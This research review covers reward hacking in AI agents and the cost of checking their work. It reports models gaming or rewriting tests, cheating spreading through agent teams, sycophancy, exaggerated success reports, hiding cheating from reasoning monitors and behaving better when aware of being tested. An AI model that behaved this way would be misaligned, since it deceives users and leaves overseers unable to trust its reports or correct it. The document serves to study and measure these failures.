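Most studies of inferred intent cannot distinguish a model that misunderstood the request from one that was trained towards the wrong goal. A model that deletes the wrong files may not have inferred that they mattered, or it may have learned in training that finishing quickly earns a higher score than checking for backups. Researchers could check by asking the model, before it starts, what the user would object to. If it lists deleting files that have no backup and then deletes them anyway, it understood the request, and the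 training objective becomes the more likely explanation. Researchers could test that explanation by giving the same request to copies of the model trained with different rewards.

Neither remedy helps much if the user has not yet decided what they want, as with the chief executive who has to see a draft first. The parties to the contracts had agreed on each hidden term, so every question had a right answer. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that gaps in real disputes may be harder to fill, because some involve events nobody foresaw or points the parties chose not to settle. In such cases the model has to make the choice itself, because there is no hidden preference to discover.

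## Reward hacking on exact tests and on graded judgement

Most documented cases of reward hacking come from programming, which has some of the most exact tests of any work that people give AI. This is surprising if loosely specified goals are the main danger. Exact tests may encourage AI systems to game them, or gaming may be just as common in work graded by judgement but harder to see. The second explanation probably accounts for more of the difference, although AI systems also cheat much more when they know exactly what counts as a pass.

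### Rates on coding tests

In 2025, METR found that frontier models often gamed its research-engineering tasks, and that asking them not to made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures for one comparison. The rate of gaming was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent repeat in which OpenAI's o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Clearer instructions again didn't help, but describing a more concrete situation reduced the number to three in ten.

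In studies like these, someone has to decide whether a method was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that judgement by changing the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A correct program must fail this test, so a model can pass it only by cheating.

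GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated on 2.9%. Nobody can complete these tasks honestly, so the rates don't show how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory puzzles even when the instructions mentioned only the description and told them not to modify the tests. This suggests that they weren't just doing what they were told. The loosest instructions in the study left that possibility open, because they asked for a program that followed the description *and* passed all the tests, which was impossible.

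Reward hacking rates from 2026 vary widely. Rogero collected the first two rows below from METR and the software company Cursor. The next two come from Anthropic's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*. The last two come from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

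| What counted as reward hacking | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to game a task in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% of attempts |
| Finding a known solution instead of working one out, on SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of successful solutions |
| Gaming an impossible coding problem | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| Gaming an impossible coding problem | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
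| Gaming one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gaming one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These numbers don't form a trend, because they count different things. Gray Swan's scenarios include some failures of judgement. In one, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been trying to raise a score, or it may have missed an unstated requirement.

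It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor found they generally do, except for GPT models, while Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except for Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking.

Agents also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce searched real programming sessions from SWE-chat for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

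### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents that work in teams can learn from each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade gaming the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

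Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents did not receive it, 4 of 68 did.

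In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This contrast probably exaggerates the influence of teammates, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead others to cheat too. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. When it contained none, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, along with 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 58% and 86% respectively.

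Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study were gpt-5.6-luna, so many of the detailed findings are about that one model.

Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, which fits the effect of the sentence about acceptance. A cheat may also show agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied rejected ones. Both are probably true. Among agents working alone, seeing a working cheat with no author or label raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

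Vaid then gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and Vaid planted one cheater. The record did not show whether the system had accepted any of the code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always carry over to new tasks.

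Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Agents that draft reports might similarly copy whatever a careless reviewer lets through, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

Training on a rubric can go wrong because the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two errors. One medical training run used a strong judge, which should have kept the first kind of error low. When frontier-model judges used the rubric to compare answers from the trained and untrained models, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, frontier-model judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

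*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of relevant material by five points but lowered their appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. This happened with both model sizes and in every repetition. The reward added up the criteria an answer met, so an answer could gain marks by covering more ground even if some of its advice was unsuitable.

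The measured damage depended on the choice of judge. Without a rubric, one judge model rated the untrained system's answers higher in about two thirds of pairs, and a judge from another family did so in nearly all pairs. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the measured loss was smaller. A developer who evaluates a model with a judge from that same family may therefore miss much of the problem.

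Judges can also reward answers for claiming to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined answers that contained such claims. Their average rubric score was 0.83 out of 1, but it fell when another model regraded them with instructions not to reward the claims alone. At one point in training, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

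All three studies use another AI model as the better standard, rather than a doctor or a scientist. A judge without a rubric might prefer the untrained model's answers for bad reasons, such as a familiar style. Judges from different model families agreed on the direction of the change, which is reassuring, but expert ratings would be much stronger evidence that quality fell.

### When users' approval is the score

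In the best-known case of reward hacking on graded work, the graders were ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. By then about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

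OpenAI uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to train it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. Someone who wants to quit their job in anger may like being told to go ahead, but regret quitting a month later.

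The problem was the model's overall tendency to flatter, which is hard to see in one conversation because any single flattering reply may be accurate. Some people's plans really are good. Unlike the coding agents, the model did not break a stated rule.

OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it also happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to Rogero, the models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of that text to train new models, which made the habit worse. The habit was relatively easy to spot because anyone could count the mentions. If the reward model had instead favoured slightly overconfident advice, the same process might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

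### Do exact tests invite gaming or only expose it?

Exact tests probably encourage gaming. An agent can often see the test, try repeatedly and learn each time whether it has passed, and a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for an honest attempt that nearly works. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on contradictory software tests from 33% to 38%, while hiding the tests reduced it to almost zero. Vaid's sentence about acceptance had an even larger effect.

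But much of this evidence is about *visible* standards rather than exact ones. An agent graded by judgement might behave the same way if it can read its rubric.

The other explanation is that exact tests only make gaming easier to prove. A pass on ImpossibleBench proves gaming because a correct program cannot pass. No similar proof exists for a letter to shareholders, since a letter that pleases the judge may simply be good. When researchers apply a second standard to graded work, as in the rubric experiments, they can find large losses. OpenAI also released a flattering version of GPT-4o to the public before withdrawing it. This evidence favours the second explanation, although researchers are more likely to publish a rubric experiment when they find a problem than when they find none.

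Comparing the published rates can't settle the question because they measure different things. A coding rate, such as the 76% cheating rate, is usually the share of agents that broke a rule during one task. The rubric studies measure how training changed a model's answers overall, and a change such as the 28-point fall in appropriateness can occur without any answer breaking a rule.

A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same tasks and vary only the reward. The tasks could be medical questions with known answers that neither copy sees. One copy would train on an exact check of part of each answer, and the other on a rubric covering the same part. Experts would then grade complete answers from both, without knowing which copy wrote each one. If exact tests cause more reward hacking, the first copy should do worse on the rest of the answer, but if they only make it easier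 to detect, both copies should do about equally badly there.

Researchers could also build impossible tasks for graded work. They could, for example, ask for a memo showing that a lease allows early exit when it plainly forbids it, and grade the memo with a rubric that rewards a persuasive case. An honest agent would explain that the lease forbids early exit and lose marks. The share of agents that argued the false case anyway would be much easier to compare with ImpossibleBench results. *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions a benchmark that tests rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks, but it measures how easily the rubrics can be fooled, not how often agents try to fool them.

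Better detection would provide a third kind of evidence. Researchers could hide known examples of gaming among ordinary reports and train reviewers until they caught most of the examples. If those reviewers then found little gaming in real reports, that would support the idea that exact tests encourage gaming. If the measured rate kept rising as the reviewers improved, poor detection would be the better explanation.

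A low rate of cheating on tests is not very reassuring by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model, had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and often misses what the user wanted. This is one writer's opinion, but it is what we would expect if developers had removed the cheating that tests can catch and left the kind that only the user notices.

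### Catching models that know they are being tested

Even within programming, cheating gets harder to detect as the work becomes more complicated. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86 to 89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects.

A model's written reasoning can help reveal cheating. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues to the answers. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. But Rogero warns that if developers include the monitor's verdict in the training reward, models can learn to keep cheating and write reasoning that hides it.

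Newer models may also behave better because they recognise when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days. Still, it makes Fable 5.2's overall rate of about 10% on the same group's benchmark harder to trust, since the model may have recognised some of the other tests without being told.

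Fable 5.2 was also hard to catch. It reported numbers that differed from those in its own code, but its account of its work seemed honest, so on first reading peralice thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged it.

Anthropic's own test results are open to similar doubt. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The system card gives little detail on how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the card's other results.

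### What reduces it

Many of the remedies with measured effects apply to coding agents.

| Change | Model and setting | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stop and report flawed tests | GPT-5, contradictory puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Instructions to stop and report flawed tests | o3, contradictory puzzles | Over 85% | 33% |
| An option to pass the task to a person | GPT-5, contradictory software tests | 54% | 9% |
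| An option to pass the task to a person | o3, contradictory software tests | 49% | 12% |
| An instruction not to hack | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| An instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna, after a teammate's accepted cheat | 96% | 68% |
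| A warning from an honest teammate | gpt-5.6-luna, after a teammate's unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |

Giving the agent an honest way to finish reduced cheating the most. Forbidding cheating worked less reliably, and in one case cheating increased. METR's requests in 2025 may have achieved so little because METR told the model what not to do without offering an alternative. Even so, the option to pass the task to a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on OpenAI's models.

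Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made agents worse at problems they could solve honestly. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance but stopped only some kinds of cheating. Hiding a rubric would probably help less, because a model trained on the rubric's scores can learn what the judge scores highly without reading the criteria.

For graded work, researchers have concentrated on the training process. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step. It also has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the model's answers every 20 steps, to check whether the training judge is becoming too generous. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins. Removing criteria at random may stop a model from over-optimizing for a few of them, but it can't make up for criteria missing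 from the rubric.

Developers can also limit the other misbehaviour that reward hacking leads to. Anthropic found that after a model learned to reward hack in training, it became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. According to Rogero, it worked better to tell the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, so that it did not learn to associate high scores with disobedience. This method also has known gaps, and researchers don't fully understand why it works.

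In teams, agents are more likely to ignore a warning and cheat once the record shows that the system has accepted the cheat. After the same warning from an honest agent, 82% of Vaid's agents cheated when the record showed this, compared with 20% when it didn't. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. A marketing plan has no hidden tests, so somebody would have to read it carefully before other agents start to build on it.

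## The cost of checking work that has no exact test

An agent can draft twenty marketing plans in the time a manager takes to read one carefully. Since nobody can write an exact test for a good plan, reading the plans takes most of the time, and the company has to decide how much of it to do. Catalini and colleagues argue that the economic gains from AI will depend on how much of this checking people can do.

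### Two costs and four zones

In words, the two main formulas in their model are:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

Complexity is roughly the number of things someone must measure to do the task well. Available knowledge includes public research and a firm's private data. If computing power doubles, the cost of automating any task halves, but the cost of verifying it stays the same.

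The time it takes to learn whether work was done well varies widely. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor in new companies may wait years to find out whether a choice was good. Experienced people shorten the wait by recognising trouble early, but they charge more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half as long to check the work but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

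In the model, a firm automates a task if an agent can do it for less than a worker's wage. The firm can afford to check the result if verifying it costs less than a budget that reflects the task's value. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones (the examples are illustrative).

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: reconciling a bank statement | Runaway Risk Zone: setting a marketing strategy |
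| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: washing up in a restaurant | Pure Tacit Zone: winning a new client's trust |

Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 70% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. This number can be misleading because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both are 50% but have no tasks in common, the gap is zero, yet nobody can afford to check anything the agents do. The model also includes the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check, which is a better guide.

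### When skipping the check pays

A firm may use unchecked work even when it knows the risk. Suppose a consultancy's agent writes market reports, and a proper check costs $50 per report. One report in 50 contains a mistake that causes $10,000 of losses, of which the consultancy bears $1,000 and its clients the rest. An unchecked report costs the consultancy $20 on average, so the consultancy saves $30 by not checking. But the consultancy and its clients together lose an average of $200 per unchecked report, so a check that caught every mistake would be well worth $50.

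Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad work looks like good work until the result is known. One of their examples is a teaching program that gives pupils the answers. Its satisfaction scores go up while the pupils learn less. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for more of the damage. In the consultancy example, the firm would start checking once it bore more than $2,500 of each loss.

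This is the most robust result in the paper because it requires only that whoever skips the check bears too little of the loss. It would hold even if checking cost much less, although firms would then skip fewer checks.

### What the model assumes

The prediction that the gap will keep widening depends much more on the assumptions. Computing power appears in the formula for automation but not in the one for human verification, so the formulas almost guarantee that the gap widens as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues discuss tools that summarise an agent's behaviour so that an expert can understand it quickly. If those tools improved as fast as agents did, the gap would not have to widen.

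Once a check becomes mechanical, as when a programmer writes a test for a piece of code, it counts in the model as ordinary execution instead of verification. Verification therefore needs people by definition, because it includes only the checks that machines can't yet do. How large that category will be is an open question.

The model also counts unchecked work as adding nothing to output. If agents do 100 hours of work and people can check only 40, the other 60 add nothing, though they also do no harm if the agents are perfectly aligned with what people want. Real companies get plenty of value from work that nobody checks, provided it is usually right. So the claim that checking capacity strictly limits the gains from AI is too strong, at least for tasks where an occasional mistake does little harm.

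### Doing and judging in 19,265 tasks

In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) looks for evidence of a related division in actual jobs. Execution means producing something, such as a report or a calculation, and evaluation means judging whether it is right and fit for use. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19,265 O\*NET task statements from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. In a separate run, it scored how far a current AI model with the usual tools could do each task to a professional standard.

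| Task | Execution score | AI-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Computing payment schedules | 95 | 95 |
| Reviewing manuscripts for publication | 5 | 82 |
| Cleaning shelves, counters and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Observing nurses and visiting patients to ensure proper care | 10 | 5 |

The high capability score for reviewing manuscripts shows that AI can do some kinds of evaluation. A task can also be precisely specified and still have a low execution score. Inspecting welds against an engineering specification scores 12, not far above the 5 for deciding which research proposals to fund, which has no written standard.

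Four people also rated 200 of the statements without seeing the model's scores. The correlation between their average and the model's scores was 0.81, although two raters typically differed by about 24 points on the same task. Gan left out each rater in turn, and each time the model predicted the average of the other three better than the omitted rater did. The scores are therefore a reasonable summary of what people think.

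Gan expects AI to reduce employment most in jobs that consist mainly of execution, because a person must still be accountable for evaluation. In a worked example, people must do half of all evaluation, and AI cuts the human labour needed for execution by 10%. A job that is 60% execution then needs 7.5% less labour in total, while one that is 40% execution needs 5.7% less.

Employment in American white-collar occupations fits this pattern, but it did so long before ChatGPT. When one occupation's execution share was ten points higher than another's, its employment typically grew more slowly, by about 0.9 percentage points a year in 2012–2016, 1.4 in 2016–2019, 1.0 in 2019–2022 and 1.4 in 2022–2025. Gan found no statistically significant change in this relationship after 2022, but the test could have missed a moderate change because it could reliably detect only one nearly as large as the relationship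 itself.

Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and health care. Within those groups, the relationship over 2019–2025 shrinks by about four fifths and is no longer significant. Average pay also rose faster in execution-heavy occupations. These data therefore give little support to the idea that AI has already moved demand for labour from doing to judging.

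### How much gets checked as output grows

Gan also has a formula for what happens when AI makes output cheaper and people have only so much time to check it:

share checked = mechanical share + (1 − mechanical share) × (human capacity ÷ human checking needed)

The result cannot exceed 100%. Suppose machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100% however much output grew.

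For a company that goes from producing 100 reports to 200, this means checking 80 reports instead of 60. Its staff could truthfully say that more reports than ever had passed a check, even though the number of unchecked reports had tripled from 40 to 120.

The formula covers human capacity but not how many mistakes get through, which also depends on how often the agent is wrong and which reports people choose to read. It also treats that capacity as fixed in the short run, but Gan's case study shows that an institution can sometimes expand it quickly. The number of papers received for review by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Reviewers wrote 16 times as many reviews in 2026 as in 2019, and the number of reviews per paper has stayed near four since 2021.

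ICLR could do this partly because every paper comes with authors who know the field. Since 2025 it has required each paper to have an author registered to review. But when a company uses an agent to write ten times as many reports, it doesn't gain more people who can judge them.

The reviews may have become a little less careful. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, mostly by 2023. Gan doesn't attribute these changes to AI.

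A checkable outcome saves people's time only if somebody sets up the check. About half the papers make claims that could in principle be checked by rerunning the code, but this does not seem to have made them easier to judge. Gan found that reviewers' scores for these papers held up no better as a guide to later citations than their scores for papers built on mathematical proofs, probably because reviewers read both kinds of paper and do not rerun the code.

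### Half a working week of reading

In Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The study reported six agent hours for every employee hour, and 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that this ratio leaves out agents running entirely on their own.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department.

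| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the engineers' figure amounts to more than six million words a week for each person. It probably overstates the burden in one way, since much of what an agent writes while working doesn't need to be read. But checking takes much longer than reading, and a lawyer who reads a contract at that speed will probably miss an unusual clause.

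Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein says it includes writing specifications for groups of agents, giving agents performance reviews and having one agent review another's output.

So far, there is no clear sign that the code has got worse. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is mildly reassuring, but engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Legal opinions and press releases have no equally simple record.

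Anthropic is an unusual company because it makes the agents it studied and its staff know them well. One employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". The company also tripled in size over the past year, which could explain some of the extra meetings and coordination. An insurer that pays for every agent and employs few engineers would probably have a far smaller backlog. The study is best read as evidence of what can happen when a company uses agents nearly as much as it can.

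Having too much output to check was also the most common obstacle that other companies reported in interviews with Anthropic.

### Whether AI can check AI

AI could also do the checking. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm uses whichever is cheaper, a human check or an AI check. AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows, so in the model AI eventually replaces the human checker on nearly every task.

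They think this would create false confidence, because an agent and a checker that learned from the same material will tend to make the same mistakes. They therefore assume in their model that agents drift away from what people want much faster when AI does the checking, but they give no measurement of how much faster.

A checker's general accuracy can matter less than whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 legal memos are wrong. A checker that misses 10% of those mistakes lets 10 bad memos through. A copy of the agent may be excellent on most questions but miss 60% of the agent's mistakes, which lets 60 through. A hurried person who misses 40% would do better, even if they know less law than the agent. Running the copy twice may not help, because it will probably miss the same memos again.

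Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes. At the average error rate in Arbel and Hoffman's contract study, six models with unrelated mistakes would all fail on about one contract in 200,000, but the six models tested all failed on the same five. Those contracts may simply be hard for everyone. Stronger evidence is that on two of the five, all six models chose the same one of three possible wrong answers, though that answer may also have been the one most likely to tempt a person.

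That study tested how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers, but a model that would have given the same wrong answer seems unlikely to reject it. Tests of AI judges are more direct evidence. The automated judge of freelance projects was far too lenient with GPT-5.5. In the medical experiment, a judge from the same model family as the training judge missed some of the damage.

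AI checkers do much better when the standard is clear. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that had to enforce a clear rule against gaming tests approved only 1 of 172 cheats. When a task is loosely specified, the checker has to fill in the missing part of the goal, as the agent did, and may do so in the same way.

Human checkers also make mistakes. The lawyers in Arbel and Hoffman's study were right much less often than the models. Catalini and colleagues include no term for human error in their formula for the cost of verification. For questions like those in Arbel and Hoffman's study, sending every AI answer to a lawyer could make the final answers worse if the lawyer often overruled correct ones. A lawyer who can ask the client what was agreed is in a much better position, and probably adds more by asking than by rereading the contract.

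A firm can measure how much its AI checker misses by having people re-examine a random sample of the work it approved. If the copy in the memo example rejected no good memos, 60 of the 960 it approved would be wrong, or about 6%, so a careful review of 200 should find about 12. Reviewing a sample costs far less than checking everything, but it works only if people can recognise bad work when they review it. To judge a marketing strategy, they might have to wait a year, and even then they could disagree about why sales fell.

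### Making people's checks faster

AI can also help human checkers without replacing them. In the example where output doubles, getting back to 60% under Gan's formula would require people to check each report in half the time, or machines to do about 47% of the checking instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged. At Anthropic, the number of code changes per engineer was 5.1 times its December 2025 level. To review all of them as before in the same total time, engineers would need to work about five times as fast.

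Some checks could speed up that much. If the bakery owner's memo linked each claim to the relevant lease clause or statute, a lawyer could confirm the citations in a couple of minutes. But the links would not help the lawyer much in judging whether leaving early is wise for her business, which is the loosely specified part of the check. Suppose confirming the citations used to take 20 minutes and the judgement takes 10. Cutting the citations to two minutes makes the whole check 2.5 times as fast, and even confirming them instantly would make it only three times as fast, because the judgement would still take 10 minutes.

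Choosing what to read may help more than reading faster. Suppose ten of 200 reports contain serious mistakes and people have time to read 80. If they pick at random, they will leave about six of the bad reports unread. If software ranks the reports by risk and eight of the ten are in the top 80, they will leave only two unread.

Agents are not yet good at this kind of ranking, at least for their own requests. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents raise trivial requests with the same urgency as serious ones. Some employees have built another agent to sort the requests. That agent has the same weakness as an AI checker, because a mistake it cannot recognise will end up among the requests that nobody reads.

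### Where the next checkers will come from

People usually learn to judge work by doing a lot of it. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the simple tasks that used to train beginners and later run short of experts. In their formula, new expertise comes from study multiplied by practice, so study without practice produces none. Simulated cases can replace real ones to the extent that they are realistic.

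They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which each correction an expert makes to an agent becomes training data that helps AI do without the expert next time. An expert who refuses gains little, since a competitor will usually take the paid work. The curse partly offsets the first problem, because a task that AI has learned to judge reliably needs fewer human experts, but Catalini and colleagues treat both as threats to oversight.

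Companies seem to be hiring fewer beginners. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires after early 2025. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻. More broadly, Gan cites payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022.

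The cause is less certain. Gan also cites a study in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply once researchers accounted for remote work. Gan's own test found no fall in employment among young workers in execution-heavy occupations, but it could not detect people who were never hired.

Even if AI is the cause, any shortage of experienced evaluators is still to come. If beginners take between 6 and 15 years to become senior, the number of senior evaluators would begin to fall between 2028 and 2037. If about 3.3% of senior people leave each year, half of the eventual decline would take another 21 years after that. Gan presents these dates as arithmetic and says the prediction remains untested.

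Any profession that recruits fewer beginners ends up with fewer senior members, so a fall in their number alone would not show that practice matters. The more worrying prediction is that each senior member will also be worse at judging work. That may depend on what beginners do instead of drafting. Reviewing AI's drafts with senior colleagues, as juniors at some law firms now do, could teach judgement as well as drafting did, or faster.

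Firms could find out before the 2030s by training some junior lawyers mainly through drafting and others mainly through reviewing, then giving both groups memos with planted mistakes and comparing how many each group finds. The memos should include some bad advice that breaks no written rule, since firms will most need people to catch that kind of mistake.

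## Oversight in software, medicine, law and customer service

A radiologist can recheck a spot that software has marked on a scan in a few seconds, but a lawyer checking a colleague's plan for a lawsuit has to think through most of the case. How much effort oversight takes depends on how clear the goal is, but also on when people find out whether the work was good and who has to answer for it. The table compares six tasks in four sectors on these points.

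| Task | Goal | When the truth becomes known | Who answers for it | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: changing a program | Code that works and suits the project | Seconds for a failed test, years for some security flaws | The company or project that releases it | Running tests, then a colleague's reading time |
| Medicine: reading a mammogram | Finding cancers without false alarms | Weeks after a biopsy, up to two years for a missed cancer | The screening service and its radiologists | Another look at the image |
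| Medicine: advising a patient | Better health, on terms the patient accepts | Days to years, and sometimes never | The clinician and the employer | Much of the reasoning behind the advice |
| Law: citing a case | A real case that supports the point | Minutes | The lawyer who signs the document | Looking the case up and reading it |
| Law: choosing a strategy | The best result for this client | When the dispute ends, if ever | The lawyer, within aims the client sets | A second lawyer's analysis |
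| Customer service: answering a query | A customer whose problem is solved | Minutes to weeks | The company | Reading the conversation and finding out what happened next |

### Code review

Programmers have had automated tests for decades, and rerunning one takes almost no effort. Code review takes much more work, because a colleague has to read a proposed change before it goes into the program. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

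Of those asked how their reviews had changed since AI began writing code, 71% said they now concentrated more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. AI tools catch many small faults before a person sees the code, so the work left for people is increasingly the loosely specified part. Some teams also no longer discuss a design before anyone writes the code, since AI can produce a trial version so quickly. Their reviewers have to judge the aim and the code at the same time. (These are people's own impressions, and only 9% of those invited responded.)

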